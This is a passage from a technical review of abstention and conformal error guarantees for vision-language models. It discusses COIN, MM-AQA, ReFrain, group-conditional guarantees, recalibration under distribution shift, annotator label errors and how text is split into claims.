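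COIN avoids the usual correction for testing many thresholds by starting with the strictest and stopping at the first one that fails. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, it can choose an unsafe one only if the first unsafe threshold it tests passes by luck, which has a probability of at most δ. Taken literally, the procedure would stop at once, because the strictest thresholds accept too few answers to pass. With δ = 0.05 and a 15% error limit, a threshold needs at least 19 accepted answers to pass, even with no errors (calculated). A working version has to start at a preset threshold that accepts enough answers. The paper also describes taking the largest threshold that passes, because errors rise almost steadily as the threshold loosens, but the argument above for the δ bound does not cover this shortcut.

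The detailed results are for text-only questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its correct answers when its error rate was limited to 15%, compared with 49% under an earlier method, conformal alignment. At a 19% limit, it kept them all. Its error rate levelled off at about 16.5%, which suggests that this was the rate without any refusals. Lowering that rate by little more than two percentage points therefore meant losing up to 15% of the correct answers.

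The true loss of correct answers may be somewhat smaller, because the measure counts a trial as keeping no correct answers if its test error exceeds the limit. This scoring probably also explains why a version of COIN with the more cautious Hoeffding bound kept 92% of correct answers, while the exact version kept 79%. A more cautious bound can't accept more answers, but it exceeds the limit less often. Wang and colleagues also report that COIN controlled the error rate of five VLMs on MM-Vet, a benchmark with open-ended answers.

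### Why accuracy-only scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an error or a refusal. This is the rule with c = 0, under which a model should never refuse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such benchmarks help hallucinations persist through the later stages of training, when developers refine a model partly to do well on tests.

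Kalai and colleagues compare two models that can reliably answer the same questions. On the rest, model A abstains and model B guesses. Suppose that both can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and that B guesses 3 of the other 30 correctly. Accuracy-only scoring gives B 73 points and A 70. If each wrong answer loses one point (c = 1), A still has 70 points, but B drops to 46. Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks should change their scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

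*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks but also points to human preferences. People who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and training on their ratings can push the model towards such answers. This incentive to sound confident would remain even if every benchmark penalised errors.

The incentive argument also assumes that the model is less confident when it is guessing. A penalty changes how confident the model must be before it answers, but does not by itself make that confidence more accurate. A model that assigns 98% probability to a wrong answer will give that answer at both c = 1 and c = 9.

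When a benchmark penalises errors, a model that refuses every question scores zero and beats any model with a negative total. The benchmark should therefore also report how many answerable questions each model answered correctly.

### Questions that no model could answer from the image

A model may misread a medicine label that a better model could read, in which case the user may need a better model or a closer crop. If the dose is printed on the back of the bottle, no model can read it from a photograph of the front, and the user may need to take another photograph.

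The utility rule covers both cases if p includes the chance that the question has no answer. Let u be the probability that the image lacks the necessary information, and a the probability that the model is right if the information is there. Then

p = (1 − u) × a.

With a = 0.95 and u = 0.10, p is 0.855. The model should answer at c = 1 and refuse at c = 9. If it used a confidence score that estimates only a, it would answer in both cases.

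Evidence about refusing unanswerable questions may not apply to refusing answerable questions that the model would get wrong. Whitehead and colleagues note that a refusal method for text-based questions failed to generalise to unanswerable questions from the same domain. Tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions tend to give no credit for refusing an answerable one, even if the model would have answered it wrongly. These tests therefore measure how well a model detects missing information better than how well it predicts its own errors.

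### MM-AQA: prompts and stated confidence

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) introduces MM-AQA, a benchmark built by making answerable questions unanswerable. Its 2,079 items include 553 science, medicine and engineering questions from MMMU, a benchmark of specialist knowledge, and 1,526 questions about long documents. Slightly under half of the items in each part are unanswerable.

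The 22 alterations target the information that each question needs. Some mask or blur part of an image, hide a page, or change numbers in a document. Others rewrite the question to ask for something absent, or add a caption that contradicts the evidence. Two VLMs checked every altered item. The researchers discarded items that both models could still answer, and a person reviewed those on which the models disagreed. Three people also checked 200 items from each part. The checking models came from the same family as models in the evaluation, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness.

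The standard prompt allows refusal but doesn't encourage it. A stronger prompt warns of the consequences of wrong answers. With either prompt, the researchers could also ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and count any answer rated 3 or lower as a refusal. Each cell below gives the two main measures, first the percentage of answerable questions the model answered correctly and then the percentage of unanswerable questions it refused.

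| Questions and model | Standard prompt | Standard prompt and confidence | Warning | Warning and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, GPT-5 | 68.3 / 4.9 | 62.8 / 39.0 | 61.8 / 37.2 | 60.8 / 42.3 |
| MMMU, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 / 1.2 | 57.7 / 26.6 | 59.7 / 41.7 | 56.7 / 56.7 |
| MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 / 4.0 | 49.0 / 8.3 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 46.7 / 22.5 |
| Documents, GPT-5 | 62.9 / 2.0 | 61.7 / 58.6 | 61.2 / 53.5 | 61.1 / 59.0 |
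| Documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3 / 17.0 | 66.2 / 52.8 | 64.6 / 71.2 | 63.8 / 75.7 |
| Documents, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2 / 3.6 | 58.0 / 13.6 | 59.8 / 37.9 | 59.6 / 39.8 |

With the standard prompt, the models answered nearly all of the unanswerable questions. The warning alone raised refusals by 14 to 54 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by at most 6.5 points. This supports part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, because the models could evidently detect some of the missing information but answered anyway. Changing the incentives has limits, though, since GPT-5 still answered about 63% of the unanswerable MMMU questions after the warning. The confidence results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off of 3 using the benchmark itself.

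The estimates in this paragraph are calculated from the published rates. On the MMMU questions, GPT-5's confidence cut-off led to about 17 fewer correct answers and about 106 fewer errors, and 86 of those errors were answers to unanswerable questions. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses c points, the cut-off improves the score whenever c exceeds about 0.16. That threshold would rise to about 0.65 if only 5% of questions were unanswerable. At c = 1, however, GPT-5 would score below zero on this benchmark with or without the cut-off, so refusing every question would be better than either.

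Under the standard prompt, asking a model to reason step by step barely changed how often it refused. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to consider, before answering, whether the evidence was available worked much better on the MMMU questions. It refused 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, with no loss of accuracy compared with the standard prompt. On documents, the same method raised refusals to 82.8% but reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 46.4%.

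Madhusudhan and colleagues also had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and override it if necessary. With the standard prompt, this raised Claude's refusals on unanswerable MMMU questions from 1.2% to 82.9% but cut its accuracy on answerable ones from 60.7% to 38.2%. Allowing up to three rounds of revision did not clearly improve the results, with Claude refusing 77.8% of unanswerable questions and scoring 39.3% accuracy on answerable ones.

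Refusal rates varied widely with the type of alteration. In one test, Claude refused 78.5% of MMMU questions rewritten to ask for something absent, but only 26.2% of those with part of the image masked or cropped. On documents, it refused 86.4% of questions when the evidence had been removed and 37.6% when a contradictory statement had been added. A user's badly framed photograph is more like the masked or cropped images than the rewritten questions, so a model's average refusal rate may overstate how well it handles such photographs.

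GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released in 2025, and later models may behave differently. Madhusudhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which reasoning training made models worse at refusing and model size had almost no effect, so stronger models won't necessarily be better at refusing.

### Conflicting evidence

When a system receives video, sound and text, these inputs can disagree. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests this with 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar. The researchers start with a video, a sound recording and a written description of the same thing, then replace one, two or all three with material about something else. Each question has five options, one of which is to abstain.

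The table gives the percentage of questions refused on the half of the benchmark with computer-generated video and sound. Results are without step-by-step reasoning, except where stated. Human annotators determined how often abstaining was the right response.

| | Nothing replaced | One input replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right response, according to annotators | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
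| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0, step-by-step reasoning | 3.2 | 5.4 | 24.2 | 50.8 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

All ten models refused too rarely when nothing in the input matched the original subject. Al Nazi and colleagues also conclude that models refuse too often when two inputs have been replaced, but that conclusion depends on the multiple-choice format. With two inputs replaced, the video, sound and text may show three different things. The annotators could usually still choose an answer, presumably because only one of the three matched an option. Without the options, a user might well prefer the model to point out the conflict. When the researchers removed the options for two of the models, accuracy with two inputs replaced fell by more than 60 percentage points.

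They report that step-by-step reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to the human refusal rates. Their measure averages the gap between model and human rates over the four conditions. Three of these call for almost no refusals, so a model can score better by refusing less. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.0's average gap fell from 21.1 to 19.6 points (calculated), even though its rate of correct refusals when all three inputs were replaced fell from 81% to 51%.

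Confidence was a poor indicator of conflict. Gemini 2.5's average confidence in its chosen option was 99.7% when all the inputs agreed and 96.9% when all three had been replaced. Under the utility rule with c = 9, a model that treated these averages as its probability of being correct could answer in both conditions.

### Counting lost correct answers

A developer who adds refusals to a working model may notice only a small change in accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, a single-author preprint, shows that this figure can hide larger changes in individual answers. If L is the share of questions that the original model got right and the new one gets wrong or refuses, and F is the share that the new model corrects, then

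change in accuracy = F − L.

One method that Zhang tested, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, retrains the model on examples of refusal and gives it a signal of how well the image matches the text. The model's accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points, because 41 newly correct answers offset most of the 62 it lost. Those corrections don't help a user who relied on one of the lost answers.

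Zhang's method, ReFrain, limits the number of lost answers directly. The tests use multiple-choice questions with a displayed "none of the above" option, which counts as a refusal. Some questions are unanswerable because the correct option is missing, others because the options don't fit the question or the image is the wrong one. ReFrain works in three steps:

1. A simple classifier reads the model's scores for every possible first token of its answer and estimates whether the question is answerable. It learns from labelled examples of both kinds.
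2. On separate calibration questions, the method finds the highest threshold that keeps lost correct answers within a budget. A budget of 0.5% allows at most 12 losses among 2,406 answerable questions.
3. For a new question that scores below the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". It leaves all other answers unchanged.

ReFrain limits the loss of correct answers and, within that limit, catches as many unanswerable questions as it can. It does not limit the remaining errors. The claim filters have the opposite priority, since their guarantees limit errors but not the loss of supported claims.

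With a budget of zero, the threshold can't exceed the lowest score of any correctly answered calibration question. The calibration questions come from 183 groups, each built around an image. If a new group is exchangeable with these, then by a ranking argument like the one behind ConfLVLM, the chance that it contains the lowest-scoring correct answer across all 184 groups is at most 1/184, or 0.54%. The method therefore has at most a 0.54% chance of losing any correct answer in the new group. The 0.5% budget has no comparable guarantee for the share of answers lost.

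#### The comparison on 5,626 answerable questions

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 677 answerable questions. The training corrected 57 answers in the evaluation set but slightly reduced correct refusals, from 56.43% to 54.63%, as one might expect when training never rewards a refusal. All the methods in the table start from this trained model, and the comparison tracks how many of the 57 corrections each one keeps. The second column covers 5,052 unanswerable questions.

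| Method | Unanswerable questions refused | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected | Gains kept, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added refusals | 54.63% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 | 45 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Refusal training | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | 23 |

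At the default threshold, the model refuses any question the classifier rates as more likely unanswerable than answerable. This catches far more unanswerable questions than the 0.5% budget does, but loses 298 correct answers instead of 8. Both settings use the same classifier, so the difference comes entirely from the threshold.

Neither threshold is best for every use. Compared with the 0.5% budget, the default gives about 915 fewer answers to unanswerable questions but also 290 fewer correct answers. By the utility rule, the default is better on this test if c, the penalty for an error relative to the value of a correct answer, exceeds about 0.32. But nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable. If only 1% were, c would have to exceed about 28 (calculated). The true figure would be lower, because the calculation leaves out the wrong answers to answerable questions that the default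 also removes.

A looser budget is less reliable. At a nominal 1%, ReFrain refused 82.90% of the unanswerable questions but lost 70 correct answers, or 1.24% of the answerable questions. Zhang had also used the evaluation set while developing the method, so these results are weaker evidence than a test on fresh data.

A score that predicts correctness well can be weak at detecting unanswerable questions when the budget is strict. Zhang adapted BICR, which uses the model's internal states with the real image and with a black one to predict whether an answer is correct. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.904, but at the 0.5% budget it refused only 58.23% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 74.05% for the classifier trained to recognise them. The two scores differ in both inputs and targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap.

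#### Refusal training on new images

Refusal training further trains the model itself, here on 1,354 examples that include unanswerable questions with "none of the above" as the correct option. Unlike ReFrain, which can only replace an answer with a refusal, it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Under the utility rule, this gains 1 + c points, 1 for the correct answer and c for the avoided error. Refusal training can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which loses 1 + c points, while an unnecessary refusal loses only 1. Zhang's count of lost answers gives both losses the same weight.

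Zhang then fixed all the models and thresholds and tested them once on science diagrams that had not been used in the project. The test had 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable questions.

| Method | Unanswerable questions refused | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added refusals | 21.69% | 0 | 0 | 91.67% |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 41.79% | 0 | 0 | 91.67% |
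| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 66.05% | 0 | 0 | 91.67% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 33.33% | 7 | 13 | 92.32% |
| Refusal training | 70.96% | 4 | 5 | 91.78% |

Refusal training did better here on both rates. It refused 4.90 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than ReFrain with the 0.5% budget (95% interval: 1.34 to 8.49), with about the same accuracy. It lost 0.4% of all answerable questions to new errors and refusals, compared with 2.5% on the earlier questions. On these results, a developer with no existing users to protect would have little reason to prefer ReFrain, though one who must preserve every answer that already works might accept its lower refusal rate.

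When questions were paired with the wrong diagram, ReFrain did worse than both retrained models, as it had on the earlier questions. Refusal training caught 49.42% of these mismatches, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA caught 42.44%, and ReFrain with the 0.5% budget caught 33.72%. But when the correct option was missing, ReFrain caught 60.07% of the questions, far more than CLIP-UP EmbLoRA's 8.68%. A missing correct option is a common problem in multiple-choice tests but has no direct equivalent in open questions about a photograph.

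The comparison of retraining methods uses only one small model and one training run. Zhang also reports that part of ReFrain's gain shrinks when the prompt is reworded. A developer would therefore need to recalibrate after changing the prompt or the model, but could adjust the threshold for a new budget without more training.

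## When does a guarantee fail to protect the user?

Part of ReFrain's benefit disappeared when Zhang reworded the prompt. A claim filter's guarantee also depends on the conditions of its calibration, including who labelled the claims, how the researchers sampled them, and how a language model split the text into claims. The guarantee limits errors only on average, so even when it holds exactly, users with one kind of image can see far more errors than the limit suggests.

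### Averages that hide a bad group

Suppose that 90% of the photographs a system describes show streets by day and 10% show streets at night. Night photographs are harder to describe, so the filter needs a higher threshold to keep errors out of their descriptions. The table gives hypothetical figures for the share of responses with no hallucinated claim.

| Threshold | Day | Night | All photographs |
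|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.85 | 93% | 63% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 90% | 98% |

With a 90% guarantee, calibration on the mixture picks 0.85. The guarantee holds, but 37% of the responses about night photographs contain an error.

Separate thresholds of 0.80 by day and 0.95 at night would give both groups 90%. Daytime users would regain claims scoring between 0.80 and 0.85, while night-time users would lose those scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 and see more empty responses.

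Limits on single claims can hide the same problem. If a filter passes 90 claims about objects and 10 about counts, and 5 of each are false, its selective risk is 10% even though half of the counts are wrong. A separate limit for counts would prevent this, but if true and false counts get similar scores, the filter could meet that limit only by withholding nearly every count.

#### An audit of image classifiers

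*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) measured how large such gaps can become in CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of 1,000 classes. Conformal calibration turned the models' scores into a set of possible labels that should contain the right one for 90% of images. Because the study audited class labels rather than claims, a failure means that the set omits the right label, which is a different error from a claim filter letting a false statement through.

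After calibrating on ordinary photographs, the researchers tested the three models on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings with about 50 images per class. For each model, about 86% of the prediction sets contained the right label. But for the worst class none did, and for 10% to 12% of the classes fewer than 70% did. Chance can't explain this, because a method with a true rate of 90% for every class would almost never fall below 70% on 50 images.

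Part of the problem existed before the switch to drawings. On ordinary photographs, where the overall guarantee held, the worst class had a rate of only about 20%. Giving each class its own threshold raised that rate to 52–55%.

The overall rate stayed high on drawings because the sets contained the right label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top guess was correct. When the top guess was wrong, they contained it only 65% to 75% of the time. The sets therefore missed the right label most often for classes that a model rarely recognised.

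Raising the overall target to 99.9% didn't solve this. CLIP's worst class reached only 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Larger models were more accurate, but the share of classes below 70% hardly changed.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

All the guarantees described so far are marginal, meaning they hold on average over the whole mixture of inputs. A conditional guarantee holds for inputs with a particular feature, such as photographs taken at night. Ideally, a guarantee would hold for every individual image, but Ye, Pan and Li note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) that no method can do this exactly with finite data and no further assumptions. The calibration set contains no exact copy of a new photograph from which to estimate its error rate.

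Ye and colleagues build on a compromise by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which Li and colleagues also suggest for future work on VLMs. The developer chooses a list of features in advance. For every non-negative weighting f that is a linear combination of those features, the guarantee is

E[f(X) × 1{success}] ÷ E[f(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where the indicator is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If one feature equals 1 for night photographs and 0 for all others, setting f to that feature gives a guarantee for night photographs alone. If the only feature is the constant 1, the result is an ordinary marginal guarantee. Groups that the features don't describe get no protection of their own.

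Ye and colleagues' method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), returns a set of sampled answers that should include at least one correct answer, rather than filtering claims. A verifier scores every answer (lower is better), and CFC finds the lowest score among the correct answers to each calibration question. It then fits a regression that uses a question's features to predict a threshold high enough to admit a correct answer 90% of the time, so harder questions get looser thresholds. The fit includes the new question with a trial score because conformal proofs require calibration and test examples to be treated symmetrically.

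In a simulation with 10,000 calibration questions and ten levels of difficulty, a single threshold succeeded on 90% of questions overall but only 57% in the worst group. CFC raised the worst group's success rate to 89% with slightly smaller answer sets. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the version of CFC that stayed close to the 80% target raised the worst group's rate from 65% to 76%, and the average set grew from 1.4 to 1.7 answers.

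A claim filter could use the same construction, replacing the best correct score with each response's minimum safe threshold. Difficult images would then get stricter thresholds, and the filter would remove more claims from their responses to meet the guarantee.

Conditional guarantees also need more data. In the street example, a calibration set of 400 images would contain only about 40 taken at night. ConfLVLM could still guarantee 90% on average for that group, but the true rate would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for all 400 images. IntroConformal's published procedure needs at least 116 images before any threshold can pass at 0.10, so it would need about 1,160 images to include 116 taken at night. BCEA needs at least 49 accepted claims, with no errors among them, to certify a 10% limit. It would need 65 in each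 group, or 325 in total, to certify that limit for five groups at once with the same overall confidence (all calculated).

CFC also has a version that uses a stricter target error rate in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. Ye and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate, but the theorem bounds only the overall success rate for the particular calibration set used, not the rate within each group.

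### New images, prompts and models

Calibrating a system on sharp photographs and then using it on blurred ones breaks the exchangeability assumption, and the blurred images will more often need a higher threshold than the filter uses. A change to easier images tends to be safe but wasteful, since the filter removes more than necessary.

The size of the drop depends on how the data change. In Sharma and Dutta's audit, the rate fell from the 90% target to between 87% and 89% on newly collected photographs of the same classes. On photographs selected to be difficult for classifiers, it fell to 82% for CLIP, 74% for SigLIP and 65% for OpenCLIP.

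Thresholds for separate groups can also stop working when the type of image changes. The class thresholds learned from photographs correlated at only 0.09 to 0.20 with those needed for drawings, and using them left the worst class at zero. Accuracy, confidence and the other statistics computed from photographs hardly predicted which classes would fail, so a developer relying on them would have had to label drawings to find the weak classes.

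With labelled drawings for every class, setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class to 75%, but this took many labels. With 15 labels per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class reached only about 53%. Using the model's own guesses as labels was worse than doing nothing, because the guesses were wrong for the classes that most needed correction.

Updating the VLM can also break the guarantee, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that supported claims had an average token probability of 0.27 with LLaVA-1.5 and 0.02 with Qwen2.5-VL. A threshold suited to LLaVA-1.5 would probably remove almost everything Qwen2.5-VL wrote. They state that any fine-tuning or new model version requires recalibration, which is a particular problem for a commercial service that changes its model. They also warn that someone could design an input to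 push the model towards "Yes" when it checks a claim. Routine recalibration wouldn't cover that case, because an attacker's inputs come from a different distribution than ordinary ones.

#### What recalibration requires

The work depends on which part of the system has changed:

- After a change of image source, prompt or VLM, the developer needs new answers, new claims and new labels.
- If only the model that splits the text has changed, the old answers are still usable, but the new claims need labels.
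- If only the score has changed, the developer can keep the labelled claims, score them again and choose a new threshold.

Labelling takes the most work. Li and colleagues checked their labels on 50 LLaVA-1.5 descriptions, which contained 1,182 claims. At that rate, a calibration set of 400 images would need about 9,500 labels.

Li and colleagues suggest refreshing the calibration set periodically or giving older examples less weight. Both help with gradual change, but neither can account for a sudden one in advance. They also suggest a separate detector for images unlike anything in the calibration set. A system could then refuse those images, though its error limit would depend on how well the detector works, and Li and colleagues claim only an empirical benefit.

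A developer can also calibrate on harder images than those expected in use. In Sharma and Dutta's audit, thresholds calibrated on drawings gave a rate of 93% on ordinary photographs, above the 90% target. However, the developer has to know in advance which images are harder, and this approach restored only the overall rate. For a claim filter, it would also remove more supported claims.

Developers can check whether the error rate has changed by labelling a random sample of recent responses. Suppose a system is guaranteed to give at most 10% bad responses, and the check raises an alarm if 16 or more in a sample of 100 are bad. If the true rate is still 10%, the check raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 20%, it detects the rise about 87% of the time (calculated). Developers can then recalibrate before the rate rises further, but the users who already received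 bad responses were not protected.

### Labels written by another model

The guarantees limit errors as the annotator defines them. In most of the experiments on free-form descriptions, the annotator was a GPT model.

Li and colleagues had two people independently label the 1,182 claims and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters score the same items, was 0.85. It was 0.81 between GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-pro. Both figures show good consistency, but they don't measure how many hallucinated claims the annotator accepted.

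Under the instructions, GPT-4o should also ignore minor differences, especially in spatial relationships and specific types of object. Calling a slotted spoon a regular spoon, for instance, needn't count as an error. The radiology instructions are stricter. A claim passes only if the radiologist's report entails it, so a true finding that the radiologist left out would count as an error.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues report 86.0% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for the 372 GPT-5.4 labels that one person checked. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

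These figures also suggest that GPT-5.4 was stricter than the human annotator, which would remove content without weakening the error limit. GPT-5.4 labelled 202 of the 372 claims as supported, and the person disagreed with it on 52. If the disagreements had been evenly split, kappa would have rounded to 0.72. For it to round to 0.71, at least 39 of the 52 must be claims that GPT-5.4 rejected and the person accepted (calculated, assuming ordinary rounding). The evidence is weak because it depends on the second decimal of one statistic and on one person's judgement.

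#### Why random mistakes lead to silence

To test the effect of bad labels, Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels in the calibration set for LLaVA-1.5's scene descriptions. They chose a new threshold each time and measured the error against the original labels, averaging over 20 repetitions.

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average hallucinated share | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
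| 0% | 0.940 | 0.054 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 0.012 | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.001 | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | Below 0.001 | 77% |

The error falls because random flips make good claims look bad. If the true hallucinated share among the asserted claims is r and the annotator flips a share ε of the labels, the apparent share is

r + ε(1 − 2r).

With ε = 0.15, even a flawless set of claims appears to be 15% hallucinated. IntroConformal accepts a threshold only if the average hallucination rate on the calibration images is at most 0.046, counting empty responses as zero. At most about 31% of responses can therefore contain text (0.046/0.15), and at least 69% must be empty, which is consistent with the measured 77%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues describe the guarantee as degrading gracefully, and the limit did hold, but most users would have received an empty response.

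#### Why lenient labels are more dangerous

Systematic leniency has the opposite effect. If the annotator accepts a share m of the hallucinated claims and makes no other mistakes, the apparent hallucinated share is r(1 − m), where r is the true share. With m = 0.30, a true share of 14% looks like about 10%. The calibration procedure then picks a threshold that is too low, the filter keeps more claims, and the results appear to improve. A test set labelled by the same annotator wouldn't reveal the problem. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their experiment covers only random label flips.

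One lenient label can greatly lower an image's minimum safe threshold in ConfLVLM. If the annotator accepted the remark about camaraderie, the baseball photograph's threshold would drop from 0.882 to 0.619, the score of the next-highest hallucinated claim. Errors that convince both the annotator and the scoring model do the most harm, because they have high scores and are labeled correct.

People should therefore check a random sample of the high-scoring claims that the annotator accepted, since a filter is most likely to assert those. If they find that the annotator misses a share m of the hallucinated claims, lowering the target from α to α(1 − m) corrects for the leniency. For a true limit of 10% and m = 0.30, the target would be 7%. The estimate of m has to come from claims that the filter would assert, and it should include a margin for sampling error.

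### Several claims from one image

BCEA's certificate assumes that accepted claims are independent. Suppose the true selective risk is 20% and the system tries to certify 10%. With 49 independent claims, the chance of seeing no errors and passing by luck is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.002%. If the claims instead come in groups of ten, each group from one image and either all right or all wrong, 50 claims come from only five images. The chance of seeing no errors is then 0.8⁵, or 33% (calculated). Real claims are less closely linked, but any such link makes 50 claims weaker evidence than 50 independent ones.

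Xu and colleagues sampled one claim per image, which removes this problem if the images are independent and each claim is chosen without regard to its label or difficulty. If they had always picked the easiest object in a caption, the certificate would have covered only easy claims.

This sampling discards most of the available claims and changes what the limit covers. Suppose half of the captions contain two claims each, 5% of them false, and the other half contain ten each, 20% of them false. If one claim is sampled at random from each caption, 12.5% of the sampled claims are false on average, compared with 17.5% of all the claims.

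Treating the whole image as one observation would allow a limit on all the claims together. For each image, let a be the number of claims asserted, b the number of those that are hallucinated, and M the most claims that any response can contain. Then compute

Z = (b − αa) ÷ M.

If the expected value of Z is at most zero, then the expected number of hallucinated claims is at most α times the expected number asserted, so the overall selective risk is within the limit. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the images are independent and Z always lies in a range of width one. But with α = 0.10, at most 20 claims per response and an average of 5 asserted, certifying even one threshold with no observed errors would take 1,843 images at 90% confidence (calculated).

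ConfLVLM and IntroConformal use the response as their unit, so dependence between claims in the same response doesn't invalidate their guarantees. Dependence between images still can, for example when frames from one video or several X-rays of one patient share the same errors. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their radiology study by using 500 X-rays from 500 different patients.

### How the text is split into claims

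A measured error rate also depends on how a language model divides the text. Suppose a caption reads "Two brown dogs lie on a red sofa beside a lamp", and the only mistake is that the image contains no lamp. The table shows four ways to split this sentence.

| Claims | Hallucinated share |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Two brown dogs lie on a red sofa; there is a lamp beside the sofa | 1 of 2 (50%) |
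| There are two dogs; the dogs are brown; the dogs lie on a sofa; the sofa is red; there is a lamp beside the sofa | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| The same as above, but with the lamp's existence and its position as separate claims | 2 of 6 (33%) |

IntroConformal limits the share of claims that are hallucinated. This share falls when supported content is split into more claims and rises when an error is split, so a developer could make a system look safer by dividing its correct statements into smaller pieces.

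ConfLVLM adds up losses instead, so extra supported claims don't change the total, but splitting an error into several claims can raise it. In the first three rows, the lamp adds 3 to the loss, and the response is acceptable at a tolerance of λ = 3. In the last row, the claim about the lamp's position adds at least 1 more, so the same sentence exceeds the tolerance. At λ = 0, the unfiltered sentence counts as an error however the model splits it, as long as the labels are consistent.

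How a sentence is split into claims also determines how much of it a filter can keep. If the whole sentence is one claim, removing the lamp also removes the dogs and the sofa. With finer claims, the filter can remove the lamp alone, but each extra claim needs its own score and calibration label.

This problem particularly affects comparisons between VLMs. Li and colleagues generally had each VLM's own language model split its answers, and used GPT-4o-mini for models that couldn't do so. LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated share was about 33% and GPT-4o-mini's was 5%, but this gap may partly reflect how finely each model's answers were split. Using one splitter for all the models would remove the difference in splitting, and repeating the measurement with a second splitter would show how much the results depend on the choice of splitter. Once a developer has calibrated a threshold, the splitter has to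 stay fixed, because a new one produces claims with different scores.
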